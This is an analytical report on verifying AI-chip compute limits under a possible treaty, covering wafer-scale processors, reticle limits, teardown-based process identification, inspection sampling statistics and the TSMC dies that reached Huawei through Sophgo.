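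Huawei's AI chips don't use LogicFolding yet. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the method should reach them with the Ascend 990 around 2030, and that Huawei expects packages with three or more active layers over the next decade. Huawei argues that large AI chips will need stacking because memory and power connections run along a die's edges. Doubling the sides of a square die quadruples its computing area but only doubles the edge length available for those connections.

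Manufacturers may also stack transistors in tiers within a single wafer, which a count of separate dies would miss. The process weight would have to account for the extra tiers, and *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) finds that cell dimensions are a poor guide to their value. In its simulations, the best four-tier design had cells 40% shorter than a two-tier design, but the finished circuit block, including wiring, was only 12.8% smaller and ran 10.9% slower. The cell dimensions imply 1.67 times the density, but the block achieved only 1.15 times, so a weight based on cell size would be about 45% too high.

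## The reticle limit and wafer-scale processors

Lithography machines can print at most 858 mm² in one exposure, and this reticle limit is normally the maximum size of a die. The American company Cerebras exceeds it by joining 84 exposures into one processor that takes up most of a wafer. Its current product, the WSE-3 Turbo, does as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 32 of Nvidia's H100s. It would count as a single chip under a treaty that counted chips, whereas a cap on total area would cover it without a special rule.

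### Where the 858 mm² comes from

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a plate, called a mask or reticle, onto the wafer. Standard masks are six inches across, and the pattern can fill an area of 104 × 132 mm. The lens shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size in each direction (van Schoot, van Setten et al., 2016, *EUV High-NA scanner to extend EUV single exposure*), so each exposure covers 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². The machine then moves the wafer and prints the next field.

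A die must fit within the rectangle's dimensions as well as its area. A 28 × 30 mm die has an area of only 840 mm² but doesn't fit in either orientation, because both its sides are longer than 26 mm.

KSL's *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*, a Reuters report, notes that Nvidia, Google and others design chips up to the reticle limit. The H100 fills 95% of the field and the A100 96%. Companies do this because moving data between dies takes more time and power than moving it within one. Designers who want more compute usually fill the field before joining several dies, as Nvidia did with the B200. Poor yields favor smaller dies, as with Huawei's Ascend 950.

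### High-NA machines halve the field

The newest EUV machines have a higher numerical aperture (NA), which means that their optics take in light from a wider range of angles and can print finer lines. The NA rises from 0.33 to 0.55. But EUV light bounces off the mask, and the image loses contrast if the angles there become too wide. What matters is the aperture on the mask's side of the optics:

aperture at the mask = aperture at the wafer ÷ reduction factor

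With a fourfold reduction, the aperture at the mask would rise from 0.083 to 0.138. An eightfold reduction would lower it to 0.069. Van Schoot and colleagues found that only one direction needs the stronger reduction, so the new optics shrink the pattern eightfold in that direction and fourfold in the other. A mask of the same size then prints a field of 26 × 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². *TWINSCAN EXE*, ASML's product page for the first of these machines, confirms that the field is half the old size.

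An H100 would not fit in a single high-NA exposure, so a chipmaker would have to print each high-NA layer in two exposures that meet exactly, a technique called stitching. *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes stitching as a focus of the centre's work. ASML and TSMC want to remove the need for stitching by using 12-inch masks. ASML (2026) targets a pilot line for these in 2031 and production in 2033, but TSMC intends to use high-NA machines in volume from 2030. For about three years, TSMC's customers may therefore have to choose between smaller dies and stitched ones for any process with a high-NA layer.

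If a treaty set its maximum die size at "one reticle", that maximum would halve and later double for reasons unrelated to AI. The treaty would also need to specify whether a stitched die counts as one die or two.

### One processor from a wafer

Cerebras joins exposures on a much larger scale. According to Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times on each wafer, in a grid of 12 by 7. The finished processor is a square 215 mm on a side, so each exposure covers about 18 × 31 mm, or 550 mm², well inside the reticle limit. (The square's diagonal is 304 mm, slightly more than the wafer's diameter, so the true area must be a little below the advertised 46,225 mm².)

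Cerebras connects neighboring dies by running wires across the lanes where a saw would normally cut them apart. The wires meet only if every exposure is identical, so Cerebras can't reserve the outer exposures for input/output circuits. The same circuits would also appear in the middle of the wafer, where they can't connect to outside hardware. The original WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with other devices, a sixth of the rate of a single Nvidia Blackwell chip.

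No wafer is free of defects, so a wafer-scale processor has to work despite them. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) explains that each of its cores is about 0.05 mm², roughly 1% the size of an H100 core. When a core fails, the chip uses a spare and sends data around the fault over redundant connections. At 0.1 defects per cm², a wafer-scale processor would have 46 defects. If each ruined one core, the loss would be 2.2 mm². On a wafer of H100-sized dies, the same assumptions give 59 defects and a loss of 361 mm².

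Cerebras concedes that this is simplified. Caches and wiring also take up space, and a cluster of defects could require more spares than are available. But the method evidently works, since Xie and colleagues report that nearly 100% of the wafers from TSMC are good enough to go into a server. They add that Cerebras pays for custom masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch, to route around faulty areas.

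The processor has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active. The other 7% amount to about 1,500 inactive cores for every expected defect, so most of the inactive cores probably work. The processor needs more spares than expected defects because a spare has to be near the core it replaces. But spares made up only 1 to 1.5% of the first model, from 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*.

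### Throughput per area

Cerebras launched the WSE-3 Turbo in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) describes it as the WSE-3 of 2024 running at twice the clock speed. The area, the 4 trillion transistors and the 5 nm TSMC process are unchanged.

Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* advertises 250 petaflops (250,000 TFLOPS) for the Turbo, but this is a "sparse" rate, which relies on skipping calculations that involve zeros. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that Cerebras has published no dense rate, meaning one without skipping, for the WSE-3. Xie and colleagues calculate one from Cerebras' assumption that seven of every eight calculations can be skipped. Dividing the WSE-3's advertised 125,000 TFLOPS by eight gives a dense rate of 15,625 TFLOPS. The same division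 gives 31,250 TFLOPS for the Turbo.

| Processor | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Dense 16-bit TFLOPS | TFLOPS per mm² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 814 | 989 | 1.22 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 4 trillion | 46,225 | 15,625 (estimate) | 0.34 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 4 trillion | 46,225 | 31,250 (estimate) | 0.68 |

The H100 has 1.8 times as much dense throughput per square millimetre as Cerebras's Turbo, on a process from the same family. At advertised sparse rates, the Turbo leads with 5.4 TFLOPS per mm² to the H100's 2.4. Nvidia's sparse rate assumes that the chip skips only half of the calculations. Any throughput weight in a treaty would have to use dense rates, and someone would have to measure Cerebras's.

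Memory is one reason for the low density of compute. Xie and colleagues say SRAM takes up half the wafer. At six transistors per bit, its 44 gigabytes account for about 2.1 trillion of the 4 trillion transistors. Xie and colleagues also attribute the low density to the tiny cores, which are good for yield but less efficient than larger blocks of arithmetic circuits.

Nvidia's chips keep most of their data in HBM instead. If all silicon were counted, including the HBM, the B200 would drop to about 0.32 TFLOPS per mm², less than half the Turbo's figure.

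Peak rates also understate the wafer's advantage when a language model writes text for a single user. The chip then has to read a large amount of data for every few calculations, and HBM is too slow to keep a GPU busy. Xie and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's chips could reach at most dozens or hundreds of TFLOPS, while the WSE-3 could in theory reach its full 15,625. GPUs do better when they serve many users at once, because they have far more memory than the WSE-3.

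Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the Turbo's doubled speed to higher power and clock speed. ServeTheHome infers that it draws around 54 kW per wafer, up from about 27. Counting wafers or silicon area would not capture this change, even if the count were weighted by manufacturing process.

### What breaks when one wafer is one chip

A limit on the number of chips per fab, as in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, would be a poor way to limit compute, because a fab could fill its quota with wafer-scale processors and produce about 32 times as much compute as with H100s.

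Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. At 54 kW each, that is enough to power at most 14,000 Turbos, which together would have the compute of about 440,000 H100s. That is half the compute Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, from less than 1% as many units.

A limit on die size fails in a different way, because its effect depends on how a die is defined. If a die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, a treaty would ban the WSE-3 Turbo, which is 54 times the reticle limit, but allow the H100, which does more 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre. If a die is the area printed in one exposure, the WSE-3 Turbo consists of 84 dies of 550 mm² each, well within the limit. Both definitions have some support in ordinary usage. Xie and colleagues call the 84 exposures dies, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology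 with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) also describes the design as connecting dies on a wafer.

Adding up area avoids the question. A million square millimetres allows about 21 Turbos with some 0.66 exaFLOPS, compared with 1.21 exaFLOPS from H100s.

Thresholds based on speed also work, though they can split nearly identical products. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. By dense 16-bit speed, one WSE-3 equals 15.8 H100s and one Turbo 31.6, so a single WSE-3 would fall just below the threshold and a single Turbo well above it. US export rules put both in the upper tier because of their total speed. The WSE-3's performance density of 5.4 would not have put it there, since it is lower than the A100's.

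Two ways of spotting AI chips also fail for wafer-scale processors. These processors have no HBM, so the US warning sign of 2023 would not have covered them. Cerebras does its own packaging, so inspectors at TSMC's packaging lines would never see them. They are still easy to tell apart from phone chips on the wafer, because each one is a 215 mm square.

### Good area and defective cores

A cap on good die area assumes that defective silicon is scrapped. A wafer-scale part ships with its defects and passes testing as a whole, so all 46,225 mm² would count toward the cap, including about 3,300 mm² of inactive cores.

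Counting the whole processor, including disabled cores, is simpler than deducting them, and it treats Cerebras like Nvidia, which gets no deduction for the 8% of cores disabled on an H100. If Cerebras asked for a deduction, an inspector would have to test 970,000 cores to find the defective ones, which by the company's own example would cover only about 2 mm². A company could also switch off working cores before the inspection and turn them on again later.

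If wafer starts were capped, Cerebras's wafer-scale design would help most where yields are worst, because it loses almost nothing to defects. It does lose about 35% of the wafer by cutting a square from a circle. In the earlier example, a wafer of H100s at a 70% yield gave 41 H100s' worth of compute, compared with 32 from a Turbo.

On an immature process with 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer of 800 mm² dies would yield only 9,500 mm² of usable silicon. A wafer-scale processor would have about 120 defects, but if each disabled one small core, about 46,000 mm² would still work, nearly five times as much.

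This makes wafer-scale design attractive in principle for a country that depends on a foundry like SMIC. But the estimate is optimistic because it ignores defects outside the cores and dies that a company could sell with some cores disabled. Cooling, power delivery and packaging would also be serious obstacles. Cerebras had to develop its own cold plate and connectors because a wafer this large expands differently from the circuit board beneath it, enough to crack a conventional package.

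Later wafer-scale processors may use more than one wafer's worth of silicon. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Cerebras's CS-6 system will stack DRAM on top of the processor, apparently so that the company can replace some of the SRAM with compute circuits. This would raise throughput per square millimetre of logic, and the added DRAM would count towards silicon area only under a rule that included all silicon.

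### Many dies on one wafer-sized carrier

TSMC is also approaching wafer scale, by mounting separate dies on ever larger carriers, which it measures in reticles of 858 mm². It is producing packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks (TSMC, 2026). Its wafer-sized version, SoW-X, is due in 2029 at 40 reticles, or about 34,000 mm², with 64 memory stacks according to SemiWiki.

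If SoW-X has the same proportion of compute dies as the 14-reticle package, it will hold about 29 compute dies. If those dies are like the ones in Nvidia's Rubin, they would equal about 59 H100s. *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (Shilov, 2026) gives a higher ceiling of 58 large dies for wafer-level packaging.

Buyers receive such an assembly as one part, but the factory builds it from many. Unlike the exposures on a Cerebras wafer, its dies are separate before assembly, so an inspector can count and measure them then. The 29 compute dies would add about 23,000 mm² to a country's total whether the manufacturer put them in one package or 29.

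A wafer count is more ambiguous because the carrier may also be a silicon wafer. At 42 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, the compute dies would take about 0.7 of a wafer. Counting a silicon-wafer carrier would raise the total to 1.7, although the carrier does no computing.

Assembly losses could be large as well. Mounting 29 compute dies and 64 memory stacks requires 93 bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time and the manufacturer can't repair failures, only 39% of the assemblies would work. The manufacturer would need a success rate of about 99.9% per bond for nine in ten assemblies to work.

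## Identifying a chip's process by teardown

Enforcing a node-weighted cap requires knowing which process made each die, and a producer would gain by declaring an older process than the one it used. By the densities given earlier, a country that declared SMIC's N+3 silicon as N+2 could make 22% more of it under the cap. Inspectors could check such declarations by teardown, in which they cut a chip open and measure its transistors and wires under an electron microscope. Teardowns have settled several rumours about Huawei's chips, but each one destroys a chip and identifies the process used for that chip alone. If 5% of a large fleet came from an undeclared process, inspectors would have to open 59 chips drawn at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

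### From package to cross-section

*CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for rating attacks that involve taking chips apart, describes the usual order of work. The laboratory first removes the package. Acid dissolves most plastic packages. According to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, advanced packages may have several dies under one metal lid, which a technician can mill off.

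The laboratory then photographs the bare die to record its size, layout and any markings, though markings can be misleading. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* points out that the code on Huawei's 2023 Kirin 9000S phone chip, Hi36A0 GFCV120, resembles the markings in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021. TSMC made the chips in those older phones, but SMIC made the 9000S.

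Next, the laboratory cuts through all the die's layers and images the exposed edge. A scanning electron microscope, which images surfaces, used to be enough to show a chip's essential structure. *Silicon Chip Teardown to the Atomic Scale* explains that features have since become so small that laboratories also need a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which sends electrons through a very thin slice. A gate 25 nm long is fewer than 70 silicon atoms across.

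The direction of the cut determines what the image shows. A cut across the fins shows their shape and spacing, the height of the standard cells, and the ends of the wires that run along each row. A cut across the gates shows the gate pitch and the wires that run perpendicular to the rows. One of TechInsights' standard reports includes two TEM cross-sections, one in each direction.

Finally, the laboratory compares its measurements with those of known chips. Hepp and colleagues note that naming a specific process requires a database of technologies. Under a treaty, foundries could supply reference chips from each process they declare.

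### What each dimension distinguishes

The table compares the dimensions of four groups of processes. M0 is the lowest layer of wires, just above the transistors, and M1 is the layer above it. Most of the SMIC figures come from Ahmad and Wagner's study of the Kirin 9030. N+2's M0 pitch and memory cell size, and the M1 pitches of N+2 and N5, follow from ratios they report.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N7 and N6 | TSMC N5 |
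| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fin pitch (nm) | | 30–32 | 33 | |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 | 51 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 | 210 |
| M0 pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | About 40 | |
| M1 pitch (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 | 34 |
| Densest memory cell (µm²) | 0.032 | 0.026 (estimate) | 0.027 | 0.021 |

Gate pitch distinguishes N5 from the older processes, and N+2 from N7, but it can't distinguish N+3 from N6 because both have a gate pitch of 57 nm. Fin pitch doesn't help much to tell those two apart either. Their cell heights differ by only 5%, and the measured height depends on where the chip is cut, since N6 has a second library of larger cells for the fastest parts of a chip.

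The lowest wires are more useful, since N+3's M0 pitch is 19% tighter than N6's and its M1 pitch is 33% tighter. The M1 difference comes from SMIC fitting three M1 wires to every two gates, while N7 and N6 have one wire per gate. The same ratio helps distinguish N+2 from N7. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2 is said to be a close copy of N7, which might make their dies difficult to tell apart, but N+2's M1 pitch of 42 nm is hard to confuse with N7's 57 nm. TSMC also used this ratio on N7+ and the N5 family, so inspectors would need to check the other dimensions as well.

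Memory cell size distinguishes N5 from the 7 nm processes, as long as the laboratory compares cells of the same type. The only cell that Ahmad and Wagner measured directly in the Kirin 9030 has eight transistors and occupies 0.0463 µm², almost twice the area they estimate for the standard six-transistor cell.

The upper layers of wiring reflect the chip's design more than its process. A small, cheap chip may need few layers of fine wiring, while a large processor made on the same process has fine wires up to much higher layers.

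### Rumours of a Chinese 5 nm chip

The Kirin 9000S was the first of these chips to attract wide attention. It appeared in the Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, three years after export controls had cut Huawei off from TSMC. TechInsights announced its findings after about a day's work. The die measured 107 mm², only 2% more than the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, so its size alone would not have revealed a change of manufacturer, but other features on the die pointed to SMIC. The first laboratory results placed the process between SMIC's 14 nm and the 5 nm generation, and measurements of the gate, fin and lower metal pitches then identified it as 7 nm.

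A second firm, Yole Group, was more cautious about which factory made the 9000S. It confirmed that the chip came from a different process than the Kirin 9000, but wrote that it "assumed" the process was SMIC's N+2.

The finding encouraged speculation that SMIC would soon reach 5 nm. When Huawei released the Qingyun L540 laptop with a 5 nm chip, some observers thought SMIC had done so. A TechInsights teardown, reported by the Japan Times (2024), showed that TSMC had made the chip in 2020. TechInsights expressed "high confidence" in that attribution in *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*. The Kirin X90 in Huawei's folding laptop of May 2025 was later rumoured to use N+3, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that it used the older N+2.

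### The Kirin 9030

SMIC's N+3 process arrived in November 2025, in the Kirin 9030 of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. A press report reposted on SemiWiki before any teardown called the chip "5 nm-grade" and put its density at roughly 125 MTr/mm². TrendForce relayed speculation that N+3 would be SMIC's first step into 5 nm-class manufacturing.

TechInsights confirmed on 11 December that the chip came from N+3, but found the process "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes. In June the firm had called N+3 a 5 nm process. A week after the December finding, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology", which readers could easily mistake for a claim about its dimensions.

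The December announcement contained no measurements. Ahmad and Wagner published theirs, shown in the table above, in June 2026. As a control, they also cut open the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. Any consistent bias in the laboratory's method would affect both chips and largely cancel in the comparison.

These dimensions don't support the claim that this is a 5 nm chip. N+3's gate pitch is 12% wider than N5's, and its cells are 9% taller. At a gate pitch of 57 nm, the press report's density of 125 MTr/mm² would require cells about 207 nm tall, 21 nm shorter than the ones Ahmad and Wagner measured. Publishing only the lowest metal pitch, which is tighter than in Intel's Panther Lake processors, would make SMIC look far more advanced than it is.

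The identification is more convincing because two competing firms agree on it. But only subscribers can see TechInsights' measurements, so the public can compare the firms' conclusions, not their numbers.

### Measurement error

Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nm in the control chip, the Helio G99. The usual figure for this family of TSMC processes is 33 nm, and N6 wasn't supposed to change it. Random error is an unlikely explanation because the reading was the same throughout the area they sampled. An error in the microscope's scale would also have stretched the cell height, which measured 240 nm as expected. They did not investigate further. They also measured one layer of N6 wires at 43 nm instead of about 40 nm, probably because the wires there were sparse.

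Errors of this size matter for close comparisons. If the gate pitch and cell height of N+3 were both 3% larger than measured, its density would be about 6% lower. That would erase its 5% lead over N6, but N5 would still be clearly denser. A teardown is therefore accurate enough to reject a claim of "5 nm" but not to set a treaty weight to within a few per cent.

Ahmad and Wagner took their measurements from "a handful of cuts" and ask readers to treat the absolute numbers as approximate. Each of their images of standard cells is about 560 nm wide and covers two and a half N+3 cells, while the whole die is roughly 140 mm². With so few cuts, the position of each one matters. One cut aimed at the graphics processor showed rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like an unusual kind of logic. When they mapped the chemical elements in the slice, they realised that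 they had cut into the memory beside the graphics processor.

The mistake helped distinguish between two possible explanations for the fins in the logic. SMIC could have started from lines at alternating spacings of 120 and 110 nm, or from a uniform grid of 128 nm. The memory's more complex pattern favoured the uniform grid.

Cross-sections also give little evidence of which machines made a chip. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning, which halves the spacing of the lines once, from quadruple patterning, which halves it twice. They did not try to identify the kind of light TSMC or SMIC had used to print each layer. Inspectors who wanted to know whether SMIC had obtained an EUV machine would have to look for it in the factory.

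### From process to factory

Linking a chip to a factory takes another step of inference. SMIC had published no roadmap explaining N+3, so analysts relied on its resemblance to earlier chips. N+3 has the same ratio of M1 wires to gates as N+2, the same 44 nm pitch in a higher layer, and the same pitches in its two thickest layers of wiring. The thick layers are weaker evidence of where the chip was made because their dimensions may reflect Huawei's design.

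Such family traits point to the company that developed the process, which may not be the company that processed the wafer. If Hua Hong makes chips under its licence for N+2 and N+3, they may have the same dimensions as SMIC's. This ambiguity would hardly matter for a node weight, but would matter a great deal for a wafer quota assigned to a particular fab.

The evidence is weaker for Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. IT之家 reported that the chip's two dies use the N+3 and N+2 processes, citing a pseudonymous analyst who worked from photographs. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and reached the same conclusion. According to Bùi, neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. The chip also shows that one cut per package isn't enough, because an inspector who examined only the upper die would miss the lower die's process.

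A teardown doesn't reliably date a die either. TSMC made the Qingyun laptop's chip about three years before Huawei sold it, and laboratories have also found TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Packages often carry a date code, such as week 45 of 2025 on a Chinese memory package in a Mate 80 phone. But the code gives the packaging date, and the dies could have spent years in a die bank before then.

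A teardown also cannot establish how many chips exist. The Kirin 9000S proved that SMIC could make working 7 nm dies, but the chip contained no evidence of SMIC's yield or of how many wafers the company had started.

### Few laboratories can do this

Karadağ and colleagues say that preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, which concentrates practical use in national security and supply-chain work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports that SemiAnalysis spent 18 months building its laboratory in Oregon. Ahmad and Wagner say that TechInsights had faced almost no credible competition for decades, though they write for its new rival.

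Universities are further behind. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips with fin transistors, and none on the newer transistors that have replaced them in the most advanced processes. Identifying a chip's process for a treaty is easier than this suggests. It takes only a few good cuts and something to compare them with, whereas most of the academic research aims to recover a chip's whole circuit, which requires removing and imaging every layer across the die.

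Much of the best evidence is available only to paying customers. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) advertises detailed microscopy to subscribers. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* offers a reconstruction of the full set of lithography masks, with every metal pitch. SemiAnalysis also limits its analysis of materials and process steps to paying readers. A government accused of breaking a treaty could reasonably reject a finding if it couldn't see the underlying measurements.

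China might reject TechInsights' findings. It placed the firm on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. A treaty would probably need a joint laboratory, or two laboratories that each examine chips from the same batch and exchange images.

### How many chips to open

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors test a few randomly selected chips to confirm that they match an approved design. Inspectors could use the same approach to check whether chips match their declared process. The number of chips they need to test depends on how small a violation they want to catch.

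Suppose a share p of a large fleet comes from an undeclared process. The chance that a randomly drawn chip comes from the declared process is 1 − p, and the chance that all n chips in a sample do is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p = 5%, this gives 2.996 ÷ 0.0513 = 58.4, so inspectors need 59 chips.

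| Share from an undeclared process | Chips to open for a 95% chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to sample, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. Destroying 59 chips would be a negligible loss from the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. But 5% of that output is 75,000 chips, and the sample would have about a 5% chance of missing a violation that large. If the inspectors find nothing, they can conclude only that the undeclared share is probably below 5%.

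Teardowns become impractical for finding violations that involve few chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes a deliberately large fleet of 2.5 billion chips, of which 10,000 to 100,000 are used in a violation. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Even among the 20 million or so frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, finding one of 10,000 undeclared chips with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 teardowns. *Silicon Dating* (2020), a paper on detecting counterfeit chips, also notes that destructive tests restrict inspectors to a small sample, which may miss a few bad chips in a large set.

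The calculation is valid only if inspectors draw chips at random from the whole fleet. If the owner chooses the chips or withholds some, 59 clean results prove very little. Chips in the same server may also come from the same batch, and opening all eight may then reveal little more than opening one, so inspectors should take their 59 chips from 59 different servers.

A sample of 59 chips is large enough only if the laboratory is always right. If it recognised an undeclared chip only 90% of the time, inspectors would need to sample 66. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the laboratory wrongly flagged 1% of correctly declared chips, a sample of 59 from a fully compliant fleet would have a 45% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Inspectors would need to repeat any suspicious measurement on another part of the die, preferably in a second laboratory.

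Photographing all 59 dies and cross-sectioning only a few of each design could save much of the microscope work. A company that moves a chip to a process with different cell dimensions has to lay it out again, so dies from SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N7 should look different in a good photograph even if they are the same size. Photographs would not distinguish dies that SMIC and Hua Hong made from the same layout on the same process, but cross-sections might not either.

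## TSMC-made Ascend dies obtained through Sophgo

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about 2.9 million AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Most of them probably ended up at Huawei, although US export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. The dies contain about 1.9 billion mm² of silicon, more than Epoch AI's figures imply for all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Inspectors at SMIC would have missed this silicon because it was made at TSMC, where inspectors would have recorded Sophgo, not Huawei, as the customer.

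### Orders, discovery and denials

Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines, and the two companies share a co-founder, according to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia (2024). In a letter to the US Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says it ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products, then diverted them.

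In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The chip came from a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. TSMC halted shipments to a customer and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. According to Silicon UK's *TSMC Stops Supplying Customer, After Discovery Of Restricted Chip*, a Taiwanese official called the discovery an "important warning event" within TSMC that dated from 11 October at the earliest. Later that month, Reuters' sources named the customer as Sophgo and said its orders matched the die in the 910B.

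All three companies denied wrongdoing. Sophgo said it had complied with all laws and never done business with Huawei, and that it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. According to heise online, it also denied ever launching the 910B. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC acknowledges only that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted entity, and says that a foundry has limited information about who uses its chips.

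TSMC's statement could be literally true if it sold the dies only to Sophgo. The other two denials are harder to reconcile with the evidence. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 before the ban, so Huawei could have had old stock, but that wouldn't explain why Sophgo's orders matched the die. Still, Reuters could not determine how the dies got to Huawei, and the US government has not published an account of the route.

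In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm or below to China. In January 2025, on the same day it announced the foundry rule, it added Sophgo to the Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies it names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) justified the listing by saying that Sophgo was helping Beijing build its own advanced chip industry, but didn't mention Huawei.

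Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had opened an Ascend 910C and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that it had since stopped making and selling that die. A teardown can't reliably date a die, so an outsider would need TSMC's production records to check that claim.

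### The unresolved penalty

TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, Reuters reported in April 2025 (*TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, BusinessWorld). Export control rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, and Patel and colleagues estimate that the wafers cost about $500 million. The Commerce Department usually starts by sending a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond. When Reuters reported this, the department had taken no public action against TSMC.

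Several later accounts treat the fine as settled, but the Commerce Department can't have fined TSMC a billion dollars by February 2026. Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined", Notebookcheck wrote that it already had been, and in December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the department for holding TSMC accountable. In February 2026, the department fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls that the second-highest penalty in the history of the department's export bureau. A 2023 penalty of $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate was higher, so a billion-dollar fine against TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest.

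In August 2026, the House committee still called TSMC's penalty "potential". The Commerce Department, Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC did not respond to Alper's requests for comment that month. No charge or settlement appears to have become public since.

### Converting the dies to area and wafers

Patel and colleagues estimate 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million dies. The two estimates agree, but they may be based on the same information. The House committee's 2026 letter cites Patel and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

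If each die measures 665 mm², the total area is:

2.9 million × 665 mm² ≈ 1.93 billion mm²

That is about a fifth of the logic silicon in Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The die area is an estimate, and TSMC's version of the die may differ in size from SMIC's. A 5% error in the die area would change the total by about 100 million mm².

A wafer holds about 76 dies of this size. At 0.05 defects per cm², the figure used earlier for a mature TSMC process, 72% of them would work:

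2.9 million ÷ (76 × 0.72) ≈ 53,000 wafers

If the estimate of 2.9 million includes faulty dies, about 38,000 wafers would have been enough. As a rough check, a total price of $500 million works out to about $9,400 per wafer for 53,000 wafers, or $13,100 for 38,000. Common estimates for TSMC's 7 nm wafers are around $10,000, which favours the higher count.

Sophgo's 53,000 wafers, spread over two years, come to about 2,200 a month. TSMC's yearly output in the 5 nm and 3 nm classes alone is more than a hundred times Sophgo's yearly order, so nobody would have noticed the order by looking at TSMC's total production. But the finished chips would equal about 1.15 million H100s in peak 16-bit speed, or about 920,000 if a fifth of the packages failed. Both figures are higher than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

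### One model number, two foundries

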